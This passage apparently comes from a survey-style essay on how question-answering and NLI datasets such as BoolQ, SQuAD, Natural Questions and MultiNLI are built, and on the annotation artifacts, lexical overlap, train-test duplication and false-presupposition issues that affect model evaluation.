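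| Dataset | Did the asker know the answer? | Did the asker see the text? | BM25 | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | No | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | No | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | No | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Yes | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

The learned search method scored 7 to 19 points higher on every dataset where the askers didn't know the answer, and scored lower where they did. Its 13-point deficit on SQuAD is misleading, because SQuAD's questions cover only 536 articles, which makes it a poor dataset for training a search method. On SQuAD's development set, the gap was less than two points.

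TriviaQA's question writers had no passage in front of them, but BM25 still did slightly better than the learned method on their questions. Knowing the answer seems to be enough for a writer to put helpful words into a question, so hiding the passage may not remove every hint. One question, for example, describes L. Frank Baum as the "author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*" before asking what he called a house in Hollywood. However, the five datasets differ in many other ways too, and these results concern finding the passage, whereas in BoolQ the model is given it.

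### Paid writers who had not seen the text

For *NewsQA*, a dataset of questions about CNN articles, crowdworkers wrote questions after seeing only a headline and a few summary points, and other crowdworkers answered them from the full article. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) then sorted 1,000 of these questions and 1,000 from SQuAD by the reasoning they need. BoolQ lacks such a comparison, although neither set of questions here is natural.

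| Reasoning | NewsQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 32.7% | 39.8% |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 27.0% | 34.3% |
| Inference from incomplete information | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Combining several sentences | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| No answer, or no single answer | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Questions that require inference or combining sentences make up 33.9% of NewsQA and 20.5% of SQuAD. Paid writers wrote the questions in both sets, so natural questions can't explain the difference. The obvious candidate is that NewsQA hid the article from its question writers. But the difference could also arise because NewsQA's full news articles offer more sentences to combine than SQuAD's single Wikipedia paragraphs, or because Trischler and colleagues rejected questions that shared many words with the summary points. The 33.9% can't be compared with BoolQ's 61% because the two teams used different categories.

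*DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) kept the questions the same and changed the text. Crowdworkers wrote questions about a film from its Wikipedia plot summary, and a second group answered them from a different summary on IMDb. The longest sequence of words that a question shared with the text averaged 38% of the question's length for the Wikipedia summary and 21% for the IMDb one. The number of sentences needed to cover everything that the question and answer mention rose from 1.5 to 2.5.

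On questions whose answer appears word for word in the text, a model of the time scored an F1 of 57.5 with the summary the question was written from and 26.3 with the other summary. The IMDb summaries are longer, averaging 926 words against 580, but a wide gap remained when Saha and colleagues shortened them to a similar length, keeping the text around the answer. Training on both kinds of example helped, and the best score with the other summary was 39.3. Some of the remaining drop must come from a poorer fit between question and text. The second group found 13% of the questions unanswerable, and for 38% the answers from the two summaries had no words in common.

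Even so, DuoRC is the clearest evidence on this point, because the same written questions became harder when paired with a text their writers had not seen. TyDi QA and NewsQA support the same conclusion, and paid annotators wrote the questions in all three datasets. At least part of the benefit that Clark, Lee and colleagues credit to having annotators "only" answer therefore comes from not showing question writers the text used to answer, and a dataset builder can do that while still paying people to write questions.

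### The comparison that BoolQ did not make

BoolQ differs from a dataset like SQuAD in who asks the questions, their yes/no format, how they are filtered and how annotators pick the passages. Any of these differences could affect how much inference the questions need, and BoolQ has no control set of annotator-written yes/no questions for comparison. Passages matter even when all the question writers follow the same instructions. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), crowdworkers wrote questions about passages from seven sources, and technical passages led to more questions that need logical reasoning.

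An experiment to isolate the claim could be fairly small:

1. Take a random sample of BoolQ's passages, each with its natural question.
2. Have one group of annotators write a yes/no question for each passage while looking at it.
3. Have another group write yes/no questions from the article's title alone.
4. Give all the questions the same spelling and punctuation, so that the lower-case style of search queries doesn't reveal their origin.
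5. Have new annotators answer every question from the passage, and drop those they can't answer.
6. Have at least two people sort the rest by reasoning type without knowing where each question came from, and report how often they agree.

With 400 questions left in each group, a true difference of ten percentage points would be statistically significant about four times in five. If the natural questions needed more inference than both written sets, the claim in BoolQ would hold. If the questions written from titles needed as much inference as the natural ones, the more likely explanation would be that the people asking had not seen the passage. The design has one bias, since BoolQ's annotators chose each passage because it answered the natural question. Many of the questions written from titles would drop out at the fifth step, and those left might be the easy ones. Adding a group of written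 questions whose passages were found through BoolQ's own search could correct for this.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) ran something close to part of this experiment in *More Bang for Your Buck*. They kept BoolQ's passages and yes/no format, and had crowdworkers edit about 4,000 of its questions with the passage and the answer in view. The workers could add or remove up to four words and had to reverse the answer. Other annotators then answered the new questions, and the team dropped any that these annotators disagreed on or could not answer from the passage. RoBERTa, trained on the original BoolQ, was 15% less accurate on the edited questions, while people found them no harder.

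People looking at the passage produced questions that were harder for a model than the natural ones, though a simple reading of the BoolQ argument would predict the opposite. However, the workers started from natural questions and may have kept whatever inference those needed. They were also asked to keep editing until RoBERTa's confidence was low, so the questions suit that model's weaknesses. Khashabi and colleagues did not sort the edited questions by reasoning type, so the drop in performance could be due to the model's low sensitivity to a changed word as easily as to a greater need for inference.

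## What clues do annotators leave when they write the questions?

Crowdworkers for SNLI and MultiNLI had to write a sentence for each of three labels for every text, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers adopted routines to work faster. For example, a worker can contradict almost any photo caption by writing that the person in the photo is asleep. This routine makes the word "sleeping" a clue to the contradiction label, even though it doesn't make any single example wrong.

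Instructions can introduce clues too. The sample hypotheses in SNLI's guidelines included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". In the dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most typical of entailment, and clauses that give a purpose were typical of neutral hypotheses. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos captioned in SNLI show dogs.

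### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test with a recurrent network. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) later used RoBERTa.

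| Dataset | Model that sees only the hypothesis | Majority baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | fastText | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| SNLI | Recurrent network | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | fastText | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI | Recurrent network | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | about 35% | 62.0% |

MultiNLI may contain fewer clues because its texts come from several genres. RoBERTa's higher score suggests that a stronger model can use more clues, but some of its advantage could come from factual knowledge. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can classify some hypotheses without the premise.

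To see whether models that read both sentences also use the clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap suggests this, although the hard examples may be hard for other reasons, such as debatable labels. Still, 72.7% is far better than guessing among three labels, so the model was also using something that fastText had missed, most likely the premise.

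### Measuring how telling a word is

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures how strongly a word goes with a label:

PMI(word, label) = log[p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

Here p(word, label) is the share of examples with both the word and the label, and p(word) and p(label) are the shares with each one. PMI is zero if the word and label are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

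Bowman and colleagues counted words in a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI examples. "No" appears in 461 hypotheses, of which 407 are contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, the calculation with natural logarithms is:

- p(no, contradiction) = 407 / 8,500 = 0.0479
- p(no) = 461 / 8,500 = 0.0542
- p(contradiction) = 1/3
- PMI = log[0.0479 / (0.0542 × 1/3)] = log 2.65 = 0.97

A hypothesis containing "no" is 2.65 times as likely to be a contradiction as a hypothesis picked at random. If the three labels are equally common, a word that appears with only one label has the maximum PMI of log 3, or 1.10.

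Rare words can get high PMI values by luck. "Nothing" appears in 47 hypotheses, 43 of them contradictions, which gives it a PMI of 1.01, higher than "no". Researchers correct for this by *smoothing*, or adding a constant to every count. Gururangan and colleagues added 100. Bowman and colleagues published values of 0.93 for "no" and 0.72 for "nothing" for their smaller sample, which are close to what adding 10 would give.

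Gururangan and colleagues found these patterns in SNLI:

| Label | Typical words | Probable routine |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, least | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite | Add a plausible detail |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". But each of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in at most about 3% of them, so a classifier has to combine many small clues to label two-thirds of the dataset correctly.

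Length is another clue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word comes from the premise in 8.8% of entailments, but in only 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

### Do datasets that nobody wrote to order have fewer clues?

Poliak and colleagues tested ten NLI datasets. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for two of them. The other eight were made by adapting existing text or using software, and people then judged the pairs in five of those eight.

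| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Examples | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20.1 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers, turned into statements | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 6.5 |
| JOCI | Software generated them | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5.4 |
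| SICK | Rules for altering sentences | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| Add-one RTE | Sentences with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SPR | Templates | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21.1 |
| FN+ | Sentences with words swapped for possible paraphrases | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 3.6 |
| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun replaced | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

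The largest gain is in SNLI, and three of the five datasets whose examples people judged but did not write show no gain. This seems to favour judging over writing, but the comparison calls for caution, and Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by how the datasets were built.

Software leaves clues too. SPR's templates produce sentences such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise, and the gain there is as large as in MultiNLI. In FN+, swapping words often made a sentence ungrammatical, which was a sign that the premise did not entail it.

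The other is size. All four datasets with no gain have 10,000 examples or fewer, and all six with a gain have at least 25,000. On the small ones, the network gave every example the most common label, so it may have had too little data to learn any clues. Earlier work that Gururangan and colleagues cite found that negation and word overlap are highly predictive of the labels in SICK, one of the datasets that appeared to have no clues. The evidence that MPE has none is better, because even its most telling words are only loosely tied to a label. For example, only 51% of its hypotheses with "sitting" are contradictions.

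### Reading comprehension with half the input missing

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the same idea to five reading-comprehension datasets. For a passage-only model, they paired each passage with a random question. For a question-only model, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. Only SQuAD had questions written by annotators. In three of the other datasets, software removed a word from a sentence and the model had to restore it.

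| Dataset | What the model must supply | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | An answer from the paragraph | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | A name missing from a news summary | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | A name missing from a related news article | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | A verb missing from the next sentence of a story | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

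The fifth dataset, bAbI, uses short texts and questions that software made from templates. Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of its 20 tasks.

So SQuAD, whose questions annotators wrote, was the cleanest dataset, and Kaushik and Lipton call it "unusually carefully-designed". Its answer format is probably much of the reason it did so well. A SQuAD answer is a stretch of the paragraph, so a model can hardly guess it without the paragraph, and the paragraph alone doesn't indicate which of several questions the model has to answer. Guessing is far easier with three labels or a yes/no answer, so SQuAD's result doesn't show how many clues annotators would leave if they wrote yes/no questions. BoolQ did well despite its yes/no format, because BERT barely beat the majority baseline when given half the input.

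Keren and Levy (2021), in *PARASHOOT*, a Hebrew dataset built with SQuAD's method, cite Kaushik and Lipton, along with Gururangan and colleagues, as evidence that the method encourages artifacts. But Gururangan and colleagues studied natural language inference, and Kaushik and Lipton did not find artifacts in SQuAD. Keren and Levy used the method anyway because it needs far fewer resources than newer ones. They collected 3,038 questions for under $800, including the data they discarded.

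### Matching words in SQuAD

Leaving out the question or the passage can't expose a clue that lies in the words they share. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this by adding a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. They made each sentence in four steps:

1. Swap names and numbers in the question for similar ones, and other words for their opposites. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
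2. Choose a false answer of roughly the same type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

They ran 16 published models on 1,000 questions and had crowdworkers answer the same questions. The scores are F1:

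| Paragraph | Average of 16 models | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With one misleading sentence, picked at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With whichever misleading sentence did the most harm | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The crowdworkers' drop in the last row is mostly due to ordinary slips, because their score is based on the worst of several attempts, so any mistake counts. In the four models Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. The models did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. For one of them, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

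This fits the idea that SQuAD's high lexical overlap taught models to match words. But Jia and Liang built the misleading sentences out of the questions, so sentences built the same way from natural questions would share many words with them too. Without a test on natural questions, we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from the way SQuAD's questions were written.

Training one model on such sentences raised its score on the misleading paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4, apparently because it learned to ignore the last sentence. The trained model scored only 39.2 when the sentences came at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers.

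All these models are older than BERT, and later, larger models relied less on shared words. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) had crowdworkers take 365 questions from SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and reword them to share more words with the passage. The smaller of two versions of ELECTRA, a successor to BERT, recognised 90.5% of the answerable questions but only 54.6% of the unanswerable ones. The larger version recognised 91.1% and 72.3%.

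### Learning one annotator's habits

A model can also learn how particular people write. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested for this in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets without passages, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. OpenBookQA's questions were written by 84 people, one of whom wrote nearly a quarter of them.

| BERT's results | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MultiNLI |
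|---|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy when told who wrote each example | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| F1 for recognising the most productive annotators | 0.80 (top annotator) | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Change on groups of annotators absent from training (points) | −23 to −12 | −10 to +7 | −5 to +3 |

The gain in CommonsenseQA from knowing the writer could be due to chance. Lower scores on new annotators could also mean that those people wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out all the examples by one productive annotator, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions were not especially hard once the model had seen that person's writing. Accuracy hardly changed in MultiNLI, which therefore shows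 little sign of annotator-specific clues on this test, although models can predict its labels better than chance from the hypothesis alone.

Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. The problem should hardly arise with search queries, because so many people write them. The annotators who pick passages and answers for natural questions may have their own habits, which this study did not examine.

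### Do current models still benefit from clues?

Recent evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice exams, where researchers can show a model the options without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three benchmarks ranging from school to graduate level. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option school science questions. Letting models reason before answering raised their options-only scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

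Some of this success comes from careless writing. For a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which was correct, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

But Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without the question isn't always a flaw. Models often guessed the missing question in their written reasoning and then answered it. On ARC, these guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Working out a question from its options takes some of the knowledge that the exam is supposed to test. However, the models may have seen the questions during training, and their written reasoning may not show how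 they chose their answers.

The argument builds on *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, a 2022 paper by Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger. To find out whether a model relies on a clue when it has the full input, researchers have to change the clue and see whether the model's answer changes. The gas stove test explains the model's guess from the options alone, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same trick when it also has the question.

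Clues are difficult to remove once the examples are written. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if builders delete every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Deleting easy examples may also remove useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that a legal exam question screened against one model may still be solvable from its options by another. The screened set keeps 8,128 of 11,990 questions. Builders can instead try to prevent clues by changing the writing instructions or by having annotators try to write questions that a model gets wrong.

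Newer models can also struggle when a question and its answer have few shared words to match. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that shares almost no words with it. For example, the sentence might state that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 99.3% of questions correctly with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

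*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on NoLiMa and on a long-text task made from SQuAD questions. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa and from 86.4% to 77.0% on the SQuAD task. The tasks differ in more than shared words, since NoLiMa also requires outside knowledge and the model may have seen SQuAD in training. Length also matters, and BoolQ's passages are short. GPT-4o handled short texts almost perfectly, so a lack of shared words alone would probably not make BoolQ hard for a model like that.

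## What flaws do natural questions bring of their own?

Natural questions should be free of annotators' writing habits because nobody writes them for a dataset. Dataset builders still choose which questions to keep and which text to pair with them, and these choices can leave clues for a model to use or exclude whole kinds of question.

### From search log to dataset

Kwiatkowski and colleagues applied four filters to Google queries before any annotator saw them:

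| Filter for Natural Questions | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The query has at least eight words | Shorter queries |
| Several users typed it within a short period | Queries that only one person made |
| It fits one of five grammatical patterns | Most queries that aren't questions, and many that start with "how to" |
| A Wikipedia page is among the top five results | Questions that other websites answer better |

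The five patterns are:

1. "Who", "when" or "where", followed by a form of "do" or a verb such as "can", or by a form of "be" or "have" with another verb later on ("where does the nature conservancy get its funding").
2. "Who", followed by any verb other than "be" ("who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s").
3. Two or more named entities, together with an adjective, adverb, verb or determiner (a word such as "the").
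4. A phrase that names a category, such as "football team", right after a preposition or a relative clause.
5. A phrase of that kind at the end of a query that has no preposition or relative clause.

A query can pass the filter without being worded as a question. For example, the dataset's list of matches includes "American comedian on have i got news for you". Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked by hand and found that the filter's patterns had kept most questions of eight words or more, except those starting with "how to".

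BoolQ uses a list of opening words instead of the five patterns but has the same Wikipedia filter. Both datasets therefore probably contain few questions that people usually answer by checking a shop's website or a forum.

Some researchers narrow the selection further. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova tested searching all of Wikipedia and kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens, which left 87,925 of the 307,373 training questions (29%). This version has become a standard benchmark, and almost none of its questions call for an explanation.

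### Popular topics and repeated questions

A query that several people type within a short period is likely to be about something popular. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that popular subjects often dominate Natural Questions. To include obscure subjects as well, it introduced PopQA. Instead of using natural questions, PopQA used software to take random facts from the database Wikidata and insert their subjects into question templates.

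The skew affects what models learn. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) tested DPR, a learned search method trained on Natural Questions, on template questions about birthplaces, headquarters and creators. DPR did well on the most common entities and much worse on rare ones, while BM25, the word-matching method, was less affected by how common an entity was. Learned search beat BM25 on natural questions in the experiments by Lee, Chang and Toutanova, but that advantage may not extend to subjects few people ask about.

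When many people are curious about the same things, the same Wikipedia pages keep coming up. In Natural Questions, 79% of the pages in the development set also appear in the training set. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used this to build two "copying" baselines for the task of picking the paragraph that answers a question. One picks whichever paragraph annotators chose most often for that page in training. The other finds the training question with the most similar wording and copies its paragraph. A third baseline always picks the page's first paragraph. F1 here combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of answerable questions it gets right:

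| Method | F1 (development set) |
|---|---|
| Most frequent paragraph in training | 27.3 |
| First paragraph | 27.8 |
| Paragraph of the closest training question | 32.4 |
| Best trained model in the paper | 54.8 |
| One annotator | 73.4 |

None of the first three methods compares the question with the text of the page, yet the best of them gets more than half the trained model's score.

Natural questions also repeat, because people word the same question in different ways. Kwiatkowski and colleagues only made sure that no two questions were identical. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked 1,000 test questions from the short-answer version of Natural Questions by hand and found that 32.5% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. For example, the test set has "who plays max voice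 in a goofy movie" and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. The answers to 63.6% of all test questions also appeared in the training set, though some of these matches are coincidences, since answers such as "8" fit many questions.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several models separately on repeated and new questions. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers:

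| Method | All | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads 100 retrieved passages (FiD) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Model that answers from memory (BART) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART did no better overall than copying, and got almost nothing right when both the question and the answer were new. FiD could answer new questions, but its overall score of 51.4% overstates how well it did on them.

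Quiz questions have the same problem as search queries. In TriviaQA, whose questions come from quiz websites, 33.6% of test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. Both datasets split their questions at random, so near-duplicates can end up in both the training and test sets. Builders could reduce the overlap by keeping similar questions in the same set, but many questions would still be about a few popular subjects.

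### Questions that annotators reject as bad

After the automatic filters, annotators for Natural Questions mark a question as bad if it is ambiguous, incomprehensible, a request for an opinion or not clearly a request for facts. They also reject questions that depend on a clear *false presupposition*, an untrue assumption built into the question. The title of a 2021 paper by Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, is an example. Google answered that question with "Thomas Edison" in January 2021, but giving any name implies that a linguist invented the lightbulb.

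Yes/no questions have the same problem. An invented example is "Did Marie Curie discover uranium in Paris?" "Yes" is false, and "no" suggests that she discovered it somewhere else, although she didn't discover it at all. Ambiguous questions have several defensible answers, which can also make annotators disagree. In both cases there is no single gold label to score a model against, so Natural Questions counts the question as unanswered.

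Real users do ask questions with false presuppositions, and some researchers have put them back into benchmarks. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked how power plants store current, which they don't. The researchers thought it would be easier to write such questions, but expected written ones to differ from those people really ask. To find false presuppositions without searching the whole web, annotators read the most upvoted reply to each question and judged whether it corrected something the question took for granted. About 25% of the questions had a false presupposition.

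Using the same definition, Yu and colleagues put the share in Natural Questions at under 5% and suggested that aggressive filtering was probably why. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because people on that forum ask how and why things work, while many Google queries ask for a name or a date. The share also depends heavily on the definition, and another team counted only 10% in the same forum because it left out questions that the reply corrected in part.

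Kim and colleagues examined 100 questions from Natural Questions that started with words such as "who" or "what" and that all five annotators had left unanswered. In 30 of them, both of the researchers who checked the questions found a presupposition that the Wikipedia page did not support. One question asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy, but Mars isn't a publicly traded company. Questions starting with these question words make up about 69% of the development set, so Kim and colleagues estimated that 21% of all unanswered questions have an unsupported presupposition. A presupposition that can't be verified from one page isn't necessarily false, so this figure doesn't conflict with the estimate of under 5%.

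Five raters compared possible responses to 100 natural questions that contained an unsupported assumption. They preferred a response that pointed out the assumption to one that only called the question unanswerable. A benchmark that accepts "no answer" as fully correct gives models no credit for this more useful response.

Putting these questions back raises the issue of how many to include. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, examined 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Many benchmarks for false presuppositions contain a much higher share, up to 100%. Wang and colleagues instead weight a method's score by the natural rate:

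expected score = 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T

F is the score on questions with a false presupposition and T is the score on ordinary questions, both on a scale from 1 to 5. A hypothetical method that never challenges a question might score F = 2 and T = 5, while one that challenges too often might score F = 5 and T = 3. With equal weights, the second method averages 4 and the first 3.5. If the scores are weighted by how often each type of question occurs naturally, the first averages 4.6 and the second 3.3.

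This trade-off occurred with nearly all the methods tested. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash working without extra documents rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. At the rate at which false presuppositions naturally occur, simply asking a model the question gave the best expected score. Natural questions are useful because they show how often a problem occurs, even if they are no harder than written ones.

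The unanswered questions in Natural Questions also contain clues. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained BERT to predict from the question alone whether annotators had found an answer:

| Dataset | Who made the unanswerable questions? | Majority baseline | Question only | Model with question and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search users | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
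| TyDi QA | Annotators who had not seen the answer | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Annotators, on purpose | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

The question alone adds 12 to 14 points in all three datasets, so by this test the natural questions are no cleaner than the written ones. Asai and Choi looked at 50 questions from Natural Questions that both the question-only model and a full model had classified correctly. About a third were vague or weren't valid questions, and recognising these is a legitimate skill. Another 14% asked for a list or for the best of something, such as the "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Annotators often leave these unanswered because they have to find the whole answer in one paragraph or table, so a model that learns to label "top 10" questions as unanswerable is learning a rule of the annotation procedure.

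### How the choice of text leaves clues

Someone who hasn't seen a text can't copy its wording, but a search engine can still favor texts that share the question's words, so examples with the least overlap are most likely to be missing from the dataset. Suppose a person asks about heart attacks and the best article uses only the term "myocardial infarction". An engine that only matches words will rank that article low, and annotators will instead see one that repeats "heart attack". If they find an answer there, the dataset gains an example with high lexical overlap. If they don't, the question counts as unanswerable, and a dataset like BoolQ leaves it out.

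*BEIR* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for search methods, reports this bias in many of its datasets. The builders of these datasets used word matching to find candidate texts for annotators to judge, and scoring treats every unjudged text as irrelevant, including good ones that share no words with the query. One dataset, TREC-COVID, combined results from many search systems to reduce the bias. Even so, annotators had judged all but 6.4% of the top ten results from BM25, a word-matching method, and *BEIR* concludes that the judgements still favour such methods.

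Google does more than match words, so the effect on Natural Questions and BoolQ should be smaller. Lee, Chang and Toutanova call the bias towards a search tool's own results "moderate". Clark, Choi and colleagues also used Google to choose the articles for TyDi QA, but its English questions shared only a quarter as many words with the text around the answer as XQuAD's. Search seems to restore some, but far from all, of the word overlap that asking natural questions avoids.

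The position of the answer is another clue. Bonadiman and Moschitti (2020), in *A Study on Efficiency, Accuracy and Document Structure for Answer Sentence Selection*, measured how often two simple rules find the sentence or paragraph that contains the answer:

| Dataset | Random choice | Most words shared with the question | First in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.3% | 65.5% | 30.5% |
| WikiQA (Bing queries) | 14.4% | 32.5% | 46.1% |
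| Natural Questions | 3.2% | 23.1% | 46.1% |

In both datasets of search queries, position is a better clue to where the answer is than words shared with the question, while the reverse is true in SQuAD. Bonadiman and Moschitti suggest that people often ask about general matters, which Wikipedia articles cover at the start, whereas SQuAD's annotators wrote questions about every part of a paragraph. The instructions for Natural Questions probably add to the effect, because annotators have to choose the earliest passage that answers the question.

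Word matching does help on natural questions. It beats a random choice by a factor of seven in Natural Questions and by a factor of less than four in SQuAD. But neither the raw scores in the table nor these ratios give a fair comparison, because Natural Questions offers about 31 candidates per question, most of them whole paragraphs, while SQuAD offers about five sentences.

BoolQ gives the model a single passage, which removes the position clue, but the annotator's choice of passage may leave another. Clark, Lee and colleagues tested BERT with part of the input:

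| What BERT saw | Accuracy on BoolQ (development set) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "yes") | 62.2% |
| The question only | 64.5% |
| The passage only | 66.7% |
| Both | 76.9% |

BoolQ is cleaner than MultiNLI, but by less than the raw gains suggest. A recurrent network gained 20 points on MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone, compared with the gains of 2.3 and 4.6 points on BoolQ. But BERT gained only about 15 points on BoolQ with the full input, so the passage alone accounts for about 30% of its gain. By the same calculation, the hypothesis alone accounts for nearly half of what recurrent networks of the time gained on MultiNLI.

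BERT's question-only score of 64.5% also suggests that BoolQ has fewer repeated questions than Natural Questions. If a third of the development questions had a near-duplicate in training, a model that memorized those answers and guessed "yes" for the rest would score about 75%. BoolQ's training set is about an eighth the size of the short-answer version of Natural Questions, which makes duplicates less likely.

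The passage reveals more about the answer than the question does, even though nobody wrote it for the dataset. Clark, Lee and colleagues suggest that passages with straightforward facts, such as the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, tend to go with "yes" answers. An annotator picks the passage after reading the question, and the opening of an article is often enough to confirm that something exists or happened. Ruling something out may take a more specific paragraph. If so, the clue comes from the annotators, and replacing question writers with search users would not remove it.

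Clark, Lee and colleagues also found that the more often a question's words occur in the passage, the more likely the answer is "yes". But even when the question and passage share no words, "yes" is correct 51% of the time, so word overlap alone never makes "no" the better guess. A larger model could still combine overlap with other clues.

### Do real queries test enough?

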